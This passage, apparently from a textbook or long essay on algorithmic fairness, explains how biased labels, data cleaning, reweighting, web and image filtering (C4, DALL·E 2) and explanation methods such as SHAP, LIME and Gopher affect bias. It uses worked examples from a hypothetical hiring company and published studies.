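Sometimes the engineers have a better label and don't use it. The best-known case is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the algorithm's inputs and scores and the patients' later health records from a large academic hospital, and compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients.

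The algorithm did not use race. It was trained to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, and it was fair in the sense that it predicted them about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, for instance, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995.

But the programme was meant for people who were ill, and the hospital spent an average of $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues mention possible reasons, including difficulties with transport, work and childcare, mistrust of doctors, and discrimination by doctors. Because of the lower spending, a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that put patients into the programme automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients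 had 3.8. Replacing healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at that cut-off would have raised the Black share of automatic places from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The cost figures were accurate, so a search for errors would have found nothing. Obermeyer and colleagues instead trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the label:

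| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The new model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which matters if the aim is to save money. The algorithm's manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the bias. With a label that combined health and cost, the number of excess chronic conditions among Black patients with the same scores as White patients fell by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

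Some of that improvement is unsurprising, because the new label included health and the measure of bias counted illnesses. A count of diagnosed conditions may also miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor. But Obermeyer and colleagues found the same pattern in laboratory results and blood pressure, so their way of counting illnesses did not create the original bias. They concluded that "label biases are fixable", which seems right in this case.

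The manufacturer could still say that it had followed normal practice. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs, and non-profit hospitals and government agencies used similar algorithms. That may affect how much blame the manufacturer deserves, but it doesn't support the claim that no better data existed. Checking the label doesn't need a huge dataset either. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) applied a method called AEquity to the same problem and reported that it could identify the less biased label from 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data.

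The hiring company can only partly copy this. It could replace "hired" with "did well in the job", which is closer to what it wants to know. But the hospital had costs and diagnoses for everyone in the study, whether or not they got the extra care, while the company has job performance only for the 400 of its 1,000 applicants it hired. Changing the label would replace prejudiced labels with ones that leave out everyone the company rejected.

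### What it costs to collect better data

If no good label or sample exists, somebody has to create one. Even measuring bias may require new data. Law, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Tools for Semi-Automated Detection of Machine Learning Biases*, interviewed 11 people who trained models at a large technology company, and five said they had trouble finding out which group people belonged to. One worked with videos that nobody had labelled by skin colour. Another, who worked on marketing, could have bought demographic data but worried about privacy. That person's team had also tried two suppliers, found many errors in spot checks, and decided against paying millions of dollars for information it couldn't trust. "We can only collect so much data," the same person said about groups on which a model did badly.

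Evidence from eleven people at one company shows that some of the obstacles are real, and that a team may leave out sensitive information for a respectable reason, but it can't show how common these problems are.

Sony AI has published unusually detailed figures on what it takes to collect images of people responsibly. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes FHIBE, a collection of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The participants agreed to this use of their pictures, reported their own pronouns and ancestry, and can withdraw at any time. Their median payment was 12 times the applicable minimum wage. About 45% of the images come from Africa, compared with 3% or less in three widely used datasets collected without consent.

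To get those images, Sony AI collected 28,703 and discarded most of them. The collection cost nearly $308,500, or $10.75 per image. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. That comes to roughly $74 for each image in the final set, without counting the labor of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on it at least part-time over two to three years.

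FHIBE is for testing models, and it is far too small to train a large one. At $10.75 each, a million images would cost almost $11 million before any fixed costs. Xiang and colleagues say researchers still have to work out how to collect data ethically at the scale that training needs. When they divided FHIBE by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone together, they got 1,234 groups with a median of only nine images each. Its subjects also tend to be close to the camera and centered in the picture, which probably makes them easier for models to handle than people in ordinary photographs.

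So the second premise is more convincing for a small team that needs millions of faces than for one that needs a few thousand to test on. No one could have expected the Duke team behind PULSE to spend this much on photographs. But a team that wants to test a face system today can use FHIBE, so it would find it harder to explain testing only on celebrities.

A good test set can also show that a team doesn't need more training data from a particular group. Using the FHIBE test set, Xiang and colleagues found that three face-verification models were less accurate for people who use "she" pronouns, and traced this to the greater variety of their hairstyles. They suggest making the models less sensitive to differences in hairstyle, which may be preferable to collecting many more pictures of people from already heavily surveilled groups.

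### When there really is nothing better

If a team has looked for a better label, estimated what more examples would add, and found that the data it needs don't exist, it still has four options.

The hiring company could start collecting less biased data by offering a few places in each round to randomly chosen applicants whom it would otherwise reject, and using their results in the next version of the model. This takes time, and the launch may have to wait. The company would also make some bad hires, although 20 of the 100 women it hired by the present method did not do well either.

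The company can change what the model predicts to something it can record for every applicant. For example, it could give every applicant the same short task, remove names before marking, and train the model to predict the marks. The test might be unfair in its own way, but the company would have results for people it later rejected. If it has to keep the old labels, it can use methods that try to recover a good model from them, under assumptions about how the bias arose.

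The company can limit how it uses the model. It might let the model recommend people for interview but never reject anyone. NIST advises particular caution when people use a system for a task or in a setting it wasn't designed for. Another common limit is to have a human make the final decision, and the health algorithm gives some idea of how much that helps. Doctors could consider patients' records as well as their scores, but they corrected at most a little of the bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the figure would have been 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had picked the ones with the worst predicted health.

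The team can also decide not to build the system. NIST includes this among the decisions to make early, when people ask whether technology is a solution to the problem at all. Kusner and Loftus suggest two warning signs: a characteristic such as ethnic origin influences nearly every piece of information in the data, or earlier attempts to remove a bias failed because people changed their behaviour in response. Whether engineers ever have a duty to refuse is a separate question, but the hiring company could manage without the system. One person could read 1,000 applications in about four weeks, at ten minutes each. However, that person might be one of the recruiters whose decisions made the records biased.

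## Cleaning the data and checking what the cleaning changed

Suppose the hiring company keeps its 1,000 records and tells its engineers to clean them. They might correct errors, delete the column for sex, change some of the labels, or give some records more weight than others. These methods rest on different assumptions about what is wrong with the data, and any of them can leave the gap between men and women unchanged or widen it.

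### Repairing errors and missing values

In routine cleaning, engineers look for blanks, implausible numbers and doubtful labels, then delete or replace them. Most of this work isn't about fairness. Much of it is automated, because many models can't handle blanks and some companies retrain their models every night.

Whether deleting incomplete records does harm depends partly on why the values are missing. In *Fairness and Missing Values*, Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues (2019) describe three possibilities. A computer fault might erase salaries at random. Women might leave the salary question blank more often than men, so that a recorded characteristic explains the blanks. Or badly paid people might leave it blank, so that the missing number itself explains them. Deletion is only safe if the blanks are random. They tested three datasets, on incomes, reoffending and the passengers of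 the Titanic, and ruled out purely random blanks in all of them.

Suppose 40 of the company's female applicants have no entry for years of experience, because the form had no room for part-time work. The recruiters asked these women about it in interviews and hired 20 of them. If the engineers delete the 40 incomplete records, 360 women remain, and the company hired 80 of them, or 22%. The statistical parity gap in the data grows from 25 points to almost 28, even though every remaining record is correct.

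Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found a similar pattern in the real datasets. They made six comparisons, using two protected attributes in each dataset, and the gap was smaller among the incomplete records every time. In the income data, for example, the share of high earners was 20 points higher for men than for women among complete records, but only 11 points higher among incomplete ones. It isn't clear why, and the incomplete groups were small. Decision trees trained on all the records were fairer than trees trained only on complete ones in four of the six comparisons, though mostly by very little. Some common fairness toolkits at the time deleted incomplete records automatically, so engineers could widen a gap without deciding to.

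The alternative is to fill in the blanks, for example with the average value. If the 40 women have 12 years of experience but the engineers enter the overall average of 7, the model will learn from 40 false records. Marking the blanks as "unknown" avoids inventing a number, but if nearly all the blanks belong to women, "unknown" becomes a proxy for sex.

In 2023, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues tested such repairs on a much larger scale in *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*. They trained 26,400 models on five public datasets about income, credit and heart disease, each with between 1,000 and 378,817 records. They compared models trained on repaired data with those trained on unrepaired data, and checked whether the gap between groups had changed by more than chance would explain.

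They used two measures of fairness. One was the equal opportunity gap. The other was predictive parity, which looks only at the people a model accepts and asks whether the same share of them deserve it in each group. Guha and colleagues published an extended version in 2024, with these results for groups defined by sex, race or age alone:

| Repair | Equal opportunity worse | Equal opportunity better | Predictive parity worse | Predictive parity better |
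|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing values | 37.0% | 14.8% | 22.2% | 30.6% |
| Replacing outliers | 48.7% | 3.7% | 23.8% | 14.8% |
| Flipping suspect labels | 4.8% | 81.0% | 47.6% | 33.3% |

Overall, the repairs worsened fairness in 212 of 636 comparisons (33%), improved it in 108 (17%), and made no significant difference in the rest. Harm was also more common than benefit in the 2023 version, where repairs worsened fairness in 139 comparisons and improved it in 78.

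The result for labels is less stable. It is based on only 42 comparisons, and label cleaning went from slightly harmful in the 2023 version to mostly helpful in the 2024 version. In the 2024 version, Guha and colleagues report fixing a bug in the benchmark software they built on, which had sometimes attached results to the wrong cleaning technique. The bug may explain some of the difference.

The comparisons reuse the same five datasets, so these percentages are not the odds that cleaning will harm the next project. Most of the models couldn't use incomplete records, so the "unrepaired" baseline for missing values was to delete those records from the training data. The 37% therefore means that filling in blanks often did worse than deleting the records. This is hard to reconcile with the advice to keep incomplete records, and neither filling in blanks nor deleting records looks like a safe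 default.

Whether cleaning seems to improve fairness can also depend on how engineers define the groups. Guha and colleagues compared people disadvantaged in two ways with people advantaged in both, such as Black women with white men. Filling in missing values improved predictive parity in 52% of comparisons and worsened it in 6%.

The evidence is mixed on whether these side effects arise because data about disadvantaged groups are worse to begin with. Disadvantaged groups had more missing values in four of the six comparisons by sex, race or age. Outliers showed no consistent pattern, and the software usually flagged more suspect labels in the advantaged group. Guha and colleagues point out that missing values are the only errors that are easy to detect. The other errors might be evenly spread, or the software might be worse at finding them in disadvantaged groups, and nobody had a correct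 version of the datasets to check against.

Engineers who try several repairs can often find one that does not worsen fairness. Guha and colleagues divided their results into 40 cases, each a combination of dataset, protected attribute, type of error and fairness measure. In 37 of them, at least one repair did not worsen fairness, and in 23, at least one improved it.

### When people decide what counts as an error

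An engineer who distrusts automatic repairs might ask people to check the records instead. In *The Human Factor in Data Cleaning*, AbdElazim, Islam and Milani (2026) gave 51 people, most of them in technical jobs, small cleaning tasks based on Canadian census data. The researchers had written the records themselves, so they knew which ones were valid.

In one task, participants looked for incorrect or suspicious records. Two records were valid but unusual, such as one showing a woman working in construction. Of the 51 participants, 31 flagged at least one of these, and they were generally confident. In another task, 29 people flagged a record just because of its formatting, such as "BACHELORS" in capitals or an income without a dollar sign. When the researchers showed participants records for two people, Li Wei and Wei Li, with different jobs and slightly different salaries, 24 decided they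 were the same person.

The participants were also reluctant to fill in blanks. When a volunteer's income was missing, 34 left it empty instead of entering zero. AbdElazim and colleagues count this as a bias toward inaction, but it seems to me like reasonable caution, since a volunteer may have other income.

Flagging an unusual record does no harm if somebody then checks it, but the record might be deleted instead. The hiring company's eight former apprentices might look like errors, and a model can't learn anything about them if a careful employee has removed their records. AbdElazim and colleagues did not train models on the cleaned data, so their study doesn't show how often this happens. The participants also saw tiny tables and were told to look for problems, which may have made them more suspicious than usual.

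A second opinion did not necessarily help. Of the 46 people who changed a decision after seeing an expert's flags, 31 moved toward the expert. Only 5 of the 51 participants accepted a computer's obviously doubtful suggestion that a teacher's highest qualification was probably high school. More senior participants tended to show stronger biases, but the subgroups were too small to support a firm conclusion.

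### Deleting the protected attribute

A model can still disadvantage women after the column for sex is deleted if other features act as proxies for sex.

Suppose 200 of the company's 400 female applicants have had a career break, and 50 of its 600 male applicants. The company hired 40 of the 250 people with a break (16%) and 360 of the 750 without one (48%). A model whose only input is whether an applicant has had a career break will score each applicant 16% or 48%. Its average score is 32% for women and 45% for men, so about half of the original 25-point gap remains.

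The gap in decisions can be even larger. If the company interviews everyone who scores above 40%, it will interview only the applicants without a career break, who are 50% of the women and 92% of the men. The statistical parity gap is then 42 points, even though the model was never given anyone's sex.

The engineers could delete career breaks too, but then they might have to delete part-time work, women's colleges and much of the rest of the file. In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) study the less drastic approach of transforming the features. In their example of a loan application, sex may affect how much someone borrows and owes, and these in turn affect the risk of default. Engineers draw a diagram of these causes, then estimate what each person's features would have been if sex had no effect on them. In a simple version, a woman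 with the median experience among women would be assigned the median experience among men.

Leininger and colleagues report that this worked in simulations and on American mortgage data, satisfying several fairness measures at once without a loss of accuracy. But the method needs a correct causal diagram with no important common causes left out, and a moral judgment about which effects of sex to remove. In the simulations, the researchers could compare the result with the fair world they had invented, but nobody can make that comparison with real mortgages.

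Whatever the engineers remove from the model's inputs, they should keep a separate record of sex, because most of the methods below depend on it.

### Changing the labels

Engineers who relabel data assume that some recorded answers are wrong and that they can tell which. The software that Guha and colleagues used looks for labels that clash with a model's predictions. If recruiters usually hired people with a certain record but rejected one of them by accident, the software may flag the error. But if they regularly rejected able women, a model will predict rejection for such women, and the software will find no clash with the labels. It might even flag as errors the labels of the few women whom a fairer recruiter hired.

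Engineers can also change labels until the groups have the same hiring rate. To give both sexes a rate of 40%, they would change 60 rejected women to "hired" and 60 hired men to "rejected". They would normally choose borderline cases, the rejected women with the highest scores and the hired men with the lowest.

Changing the labels of 60 rejected women would cause a different error at each of the two hypothetical companies described earlier. At the company that had turned away 120 able women, at least 60 of them would still be labelled "rejected", even if the engineers chose perfectly. At the company that had turned away only 20, at least 40 of the 60 relabelled women would not have done well in the job. The engineers can't tell from the records which mistake they are making. The scores they use to find borderline cases also come from a model trained on the old decisions.

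### Reweighting and resampling

Reweighting leaves every record as it is. If ℓ is the model's error on one record, training normally minimises the sum of ℓ over all records. With weights, it minimises the sum of w × ℓ, where w is the record's weight, so an error on a record with weight 2 counts twice as much as the same error on a record with weight 1.

The usual formula for the weights is

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label).

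The top of the fraction is how common a combination would be if hiring had nothing to do with sex. The bottom is how common it really is. In the hiring records, 40% of applicants are women, the company hired 40% of all applicants, and hired women make up 10% of the records. Their weight is therefore 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 1.6. The full calculation is:

| | Records | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
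| Hired women | 100 | 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 1.6 | 160 |
| Rejected women | 300 | 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 0.8 | 240 |
| Hired men | 300 | 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.3 = 0.8 | 240 |
| Rejected men | 300 | 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1.2 | 360 |

The weighted hiring rate is 40% for both women (160 out of 400) and men (240 out of 600). The model that used only sex would now give everyone a score of 0.40.

These weights are meant only to remove the link between sex and the label, unlike those in the previous section, which made employees stand in for similar applicants the company had rejected. Anyone who uses the formula assumes that sex and the label should be unrelated, and that the women the company hired are a good guide to the women it should have hired.

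That second assumption is doubtful if the only women the recruiters hired had excellent qualifications. Giving those women more weight teaches the model that excellent women get jobs, but nothing about the good women whom the recruiters turned down. The model still learns from their "rejected" labels, though with a weight of 0.8.

Balanced data don't guarantee a balanced model either. Suppose the engineers apply these weights and again train a model that sees only career breaks. Of the 40 people hired after a break, 30 were women, and of the 360 hired without one, 70 were women. The results are:

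| | Before reweighting | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Score with a career break | 16% | 23% |
| Score without a career break | 48% | 45% |
| Average score, women | 32% | 34% |
| Average score, men | 45% | 43% |

The gap in average scores falls from 13 points to 9. With a cut-off of 40%, the decisions don't change, so the company still interviews 50% of the women and 92% of the men. An engineer who checked only the weighted data would find no gap.

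Large weights can also give a single record too much influence. If the company had hired only 10 women and still hired 300 men, each hired woman would have a weight of 12.4, and one unusual career could noticeably change the model. Resampling has the same weakness. Instead of giving each of the 100 hired women a weight of 1.6, engineers draw 160 records at random from that group, so some appear twice or more. They can also discard records from the larger groups, which avoids repeats but loses information.

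### Filtering text from the web

The hiring company could in principle read all its records. Large language models learn from too many web pages for their developers to read, so the developers use programs to decide what to keep.

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveys 55 technical reports to find out how these programs work. The simplest is a block list, which removes text containing certain words. A toxicity classifier is a model trained on examples of abusive and harmless text. A quality classifier compares each page with text that the developers consider good, such as Wikipedia, and removes pages that are too different. Recent reports often include little about these methods. Those for ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention a strategy for filtering out harmful text.

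Some quality filters use perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N words it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(word | the words before it)).

If the filtering model gives each word in a text a probability of 1 in 50, the text's perplexity is 50. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes perplexity filters as keeping text that resembles the filtering model's training data. It also reports that quality filters trained on Wikipedia and OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users recommended, tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

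Developers who want English text usually set a minimum confidence that a page is in English and discard pages that fall below it. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) warns that this filter can remove non-standard and minority varieties of English, leaving a model that handles them badly.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, looked for such effects on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules, in which a speaker may say "He at home" instead of "He is at home". They ran 16 filters on web pages and found that 13 were more likely to remove this variety than the English associated with white Americans. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good writing, so a formal reference text doesn't always produce the expected bias.

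Based on their counts, the block list for C4, a widely used collection of web text, removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that a classifier had identified as African American Language. The classifier was crude, and native speakers who checked a sample found that many of the documents were lists of search terms or rappers' names. But a separate analysis of grammar showed that the block list had made every feature of the dialect rarer, so the classifier's errors don't fully explain the loss.

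The block list also partly worked as intended. Annotators judged a smaller share of the remaining dialect texts to be offensive or stereotyped. They still found that about a quarter reinforced stereotypes, though the three of them hardly agreed on which ones. Restoring everything the filter removed would therefore bring back harmful text as well. Deas and colleagues also found that about half of the dialect texts in C4 probably didn't come from native speakers. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements. Adding more of this material would not necessarily help a model understand the people who speak the dialect.

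Stranisci and Hardmeier measured something else, how often filters removed sentences about named people. They used samples of web pages from August 2024 and sorted the people by sex and origin. Their "post-colonial" category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. Four of their seven filters gave these results:

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
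|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Perspective, a toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier's conclusion that filtering affects women most holds for the block list, but the two quality filters removed men more often. If each sentence counts as one mention, women made up 21.5% of mentions before filtering, 21.2% after the block list, and 24.7% after the OpenWebText quality filter. These figures cover only people well known enough to appear in Wikidata, a public database, and they count mentions of women, so they are weak evidence about text that women wrote.

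Cleaning can reduce bias in text, at least by some measures. *BhashaKritika* (2025) describes a collection of artificial text in Indian languages that used web pages as source material. The paper measured how strongly the text associated religious groups with good or bad qualities. In Hindi passages written in the style of a textbook, this association was 1.14, about a fifth lower than the 1.43 in the source pages. The Hindi text still showed medium to high levels of stereotyping, and these measurements were of the text, not of a model trained on it.

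### Filtering images

The best-documented case of a filter that changed the balance between women and men comes from DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the company wanted to remove violent and sexual pictures from hundreds of millions of captioned images. Its engineers trained classifiers on a few hundred examples of each kind, then improved them by asking people to label difficult cases. They set the filters to catch nearly all the violent and sexual pictures, even if this meant losing harmless ones. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed pictures did not break OpenAI's rules.

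To see what the filtering had done, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, using the same settings but training one on the original data and the other on the filtered data. The filtered version produced less explicit material, as intended. But when the engineers asked for "a ceo", the original version produced more men than women, and the filtered version produced almost only men.

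The engineers then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. They suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised ways more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased. If the two words had been equally common before, there would now be about 91 mentions of "woman" for every 100 of "man". That seems a modest shift compared with the change in the pictures of CEOs. Some kinds of picture may have changed more than the overall count shows, or the model may have exaggerated the shift.

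OpenAI's remedy was a form of reweighting. In its own example, a dataset has equal numbers of cats and dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. Giving each remaining dog a weight of 2 restores the balance. For real pictures, the engineers trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the original or the filtered dataset, and used

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image).

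If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the original data, the image gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1% of their original values, and the model behaved much more like the one trained on unfiltered data.

This repaired only the damage from the filter. The goal was to match the original data, in which CEOs were already mostly men. The hiring company's weights are meant to do more, by removing a link that existed from the start between sex and the label.

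For the next version, OpenAI changed the filter itself. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the worst material. This increased the amount of training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women, though OpenAI gives no figures for the improvement. The model was still not representative, as the people in early users' pictures were mostly white, young and female.

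Quality filters can also change which cultures appear in a model's training data. A common method uses CLIP, a model that turns an image and its caption into two lists of numbers. The similarity between the lists is a score for how well the caption supposedly fits the image. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) describes how the makers of LAION, a collection of billions of captioned images, relied mainly on this score to decide what to keep. CLIP may give low scores to good captions about things that were rare in its training data.

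In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) collected 100 billion image-text pairs and used CLIP to select 5 billion. The filtering reduced cultural diversity even with this much data. Some of the loss may be due to language, since the CLIP-filtered set had only English captions.

Keeping more of the data helped with some problems. One of Wang and colleagues' models identified the country where a household photograph was taken 41.7% of the time after learning from 100 billion different image-text pairs, compared with 35.9% after seeing 10 billion pairs ten times each. Giving more weight to seven rare languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, improved results in those languages with little loss in the others. But the tenfold increase in data did not reduce the models' tendency to associate certain occupations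 with men or women. The added data also came from the web, which contains those associations.

Nobody can yet calculate in advance which change to the data will produce a particular change in a model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) give the example in *Position* of an image generator that should show women in each profession as often as they appear in American labour statistics. Matching those percentages in the training data is not enough, and they know of no training method that achieves this. Engineers have to change the data, train a model and measure the result.

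### Checks before and after cleaning

The engineers should first keep an untouched copy of the data and log every change. AbdElazim and colleagues recommend that cleaning tools let users reverse decisions about unusual records. The engineers should then count the records, blanks and labels for each group, including small groups such as the former apprentices.

They should also choose their fairness measures before they see any results. Guha and colleagues found that the same repair could improve fairness on one measure and worsen it on another, so a team that chooses afterwards can nearly always find a measure that makes its results look good.

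Once the engineers have cleaned the data, they can compare how much each group lost. Suppose an automatic check for outliers removes 50 of the company's records:

| | Before | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 600 | 20 | 3.3% |
| Women | 400 | 30 | 7.5% |
| Former apprentices (all women) | 8 | 6 | 75% |

If the company had hired 10 of those men and 12 of those women, the statistical parity gap in the data would grow from 25 points to 26. Engineers who looked only at that number might decide the cleaning was harmless, although it had removed most of what the model could learn about former apprentices. Somebody should also read a sample of the deleted records, preferably someone who knows what an unusual but genuine career looks like. Explanation methods can help choose which records to examine closely.

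With a large collection, engineers can test a filter before using it. They can run it on texts in several dialects, as Deas and colleagues did, and compare how much of each dialect it removes. For images, they can count words in the captions before and after filtering, which took OpenAI's engineers only a few minutes for hundreds of millions of images.

The engineers, as well as making these counts, need to train a model on each version of the data. They should keep the settings the same, repeat the training several times, and compare the results for each group on the same test records. They also need test labels that they have reason to trust. If the labels are the old hiring decisions, accepting able women whom the recruiters rejected will make a model look less accurate. Leininger and colleagues similarly argue that the supposed conflict between fairness and accuracy can disappear when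 researchers measure both on unbiased data.

The hiring company could test its model on the 200 old applications that new assessors judged, or on the results of the trial hires. The test set would be small, but its labels would not come from the decisions the engineers were trying to correct. For image models, tests on balanced sets of images can serve a similar purpose.

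## Using explanation methods to find the bias

Suppose the hiring company has cleaned its data and trained a model, and the statistical parity gap is still large. Counting the decisions shows how big the gap is, but not which features or which old records produce it. Engineers look for these with explanation methods, techniques that show which inputs, training examples or internal features a model's output depends on. (Engineers can sometimes edit the internal features too.)

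### Scoring the inputs

Feature attribution scores each of a model's inputs by how much it raised or lowered the prediction. Two of the best-known methods are SHAP and LIME.

SHAP uses a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. It starts from the model's average prediction, reveals an applicant's features one at a time, and records how far the prediction moves at each step. The size of a step depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. A survey by Popoola and Sheppard (2026), *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, gives the formula for the score of feature j:

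φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out j. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before j. The term v(S) is the model's average prediction for people who share the applicant's values for the features in S.

Suppose the company's model uses sex and career breaks, and its scores match the past hiring rates:

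| | Career break | No career break |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 15% (30 of 200) | 35% (70 of 200) |
| Men | 20% (10 of 50) | 53% (290 of 550) |

A woman with a career break scores 15%, which is 25 points below the average of 40%. SHAP divides those 25 points like this:

| Order | Effect of sex | Effect of career break |
|---|---|---|
| Sex first | 40% to 25%: −15 | 25% to 15%: −10 |
| Career break first | 16% to 15%: −1 | 40% to 16%: −24 |
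| Average (the SHAP score) | −8 | −17 |

The formula attributes about two-thirds of the shortfall to career breaks, which are a proxy for sex here because 80% of the applicants with a break are women. With 20 features, the formula would have to add up more than half a million sets, so in practice software estimates the scores from a sample.

LIME makes many altered copies of the applicant's record, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula g to the results. It chooses the g that minimises

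(weighted error of g as an imitation of the model) + (penalty for complexity).

A copy at distance d from the original record has weight exp(−d²/σ²), so close copies count most, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. For the same woman, changing only her recorded sex raises her score by 5 points, and removing only the career break raises it by 20. If those two copies had most of the weight, LIME's estimates of the two effects would be roughly these numbers.

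### Why a low score for sex proves little

LIME describes one applicant at a time, so a manager who saw that sex was worth only 5 points for one of them might wrongly decide that it hardly matters. For a woman without a career break, changing the recorded sex raises the score from 35% to 53%.

Proxies cause a more serious problem. If the engineers delete the column for sex and retrain, they get the earlier model that uses only career breaks. It gives this woman a score of 16%, and the explanation attributes the whole 24-point shortfall to her career break and none to sex, although the model still scores women 13 points lower than men on average.

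The engineers could keep sex in the file and compute a SHAP value for it, even though the model ignores it. The value depends on the version of SHAP. The formula above averages over real people who share the applicant's features, and since women average 32%, it gives sex −4 and the career break −20. Another version fills in the unknown features at random, as if they were unrelated, and gives sex 0 and the break −24. The zero is correct in that the model's formula doesn't contain sex, while the −4 reflects women's worse results under the model's formula.

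Popoola and Sheppard point out that SHAP and LIME scores reflect the correlations a model has learned rather than their causes, so a proxy can receive importance that a causal analysis would assign to the protected attribute. It is therefore better to start with the high-scoring features and check how common each one is in each group.

### Tracing the bias to training records

Attribution can show that a model penalises career breaks, but it can't explain why the model learned to do so. *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* (Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes a developer whose model wrongly predicts that a 34-year-old woman with a degree earns less than $50,000. SHAP or LIME might show the developer that her sex and unmarried status mattered most to the prediction, but not what was wrong with the data.

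Their system, Gopher, searches the training data for groups of records that make the model more biased. It measures a group's "causal responsibility" as

(bias of the original model − bias after retraining without the group) / bias of the original model.

Gopher can measure bias as a gap in statistical parity, equal opportunity or predictive parity on separate test data. It describes each group in the training data by a short pattern, such as "female and under 45". It ranks these patterns by their responsibility divided by the share of the training data they cover, which favours small groups with large effects.

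Suppose that employees had recommended 60 of the hiring company's male applicants, and the company hired all 60. For the crude model that scores people by sex alone, the calculation would be:

| Deleted group | Share of records | Gap after retraining | Responsibility | Responsibility / share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended men | 6% | 44.4% − 25% = 19.4 points | 22% | 3.7 |
| Women with a career break | 20% | 50% − 35% = 15 points | 40% | 2.0 |

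The recommended men come first, which is a useful lead if employees mostly recommend their male friends. The row for women with career breaks is more worrying, because deleting their records narrows the gap by removing the applicants whom the company treated worst. A model trained on the remaining data would have no examples of women like them.

Pradhan and colleagues call a group of records a "root cause" if deleting it shrinks the bias without reversing it. Under this broad definition, 100 of the 300 men the company hired, chosen at random, would count as a root cause even if all 100 were excellent, because deleting their records would also reduce the gap to 15 points. Gopher wouldn't report them, because no pattern describes them, but the example shows that high responsibility is a reason to read records, not to delete them.

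### Estimating the effect of a deletion

There may be tens of thousands of patterns, so retraining the model for each one would take too long. Gopher estimates the result with influence functions, a technique from statistics. If n is the number of records, deleting record z changes the model's parameters by approximately

(1/n) × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z).

Here the gradient ∇L(z) measures how the error on record z changes with the parameters, and the Hessian H measures how sharply the average error curves upwards around the best parameters. Gopher then multiplies the change in the parameters by the rate at which the bias changes with the parameters.

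The simplest case is a model with one parameter, a single score for all 400 women, chosen to minimise half the squared error. The best score is 0.25, H is 1, and the gradient is 0.25 − y, where y is 1 for a hired woman and 0 for a rejected one. The estimated change in the score from deleting one hired woman's record is (0.25 − 1)/400 = −0.001875, and the true change is −0.00188.

The method is less accurate for large groups. Adding up the separate estimates for the 200 women with a career break gives (200 × 0.25 − 30)/400 = 0.05, so the predicted new score is 30%. The true score is 35%, because 70 of the remaining 200 women got jobs. The estimate is too small because it treats each deletion as if the other 399 women were still there. Gopher can use a second-order formula that accounts for the group's size, which gives exactly 35% here.

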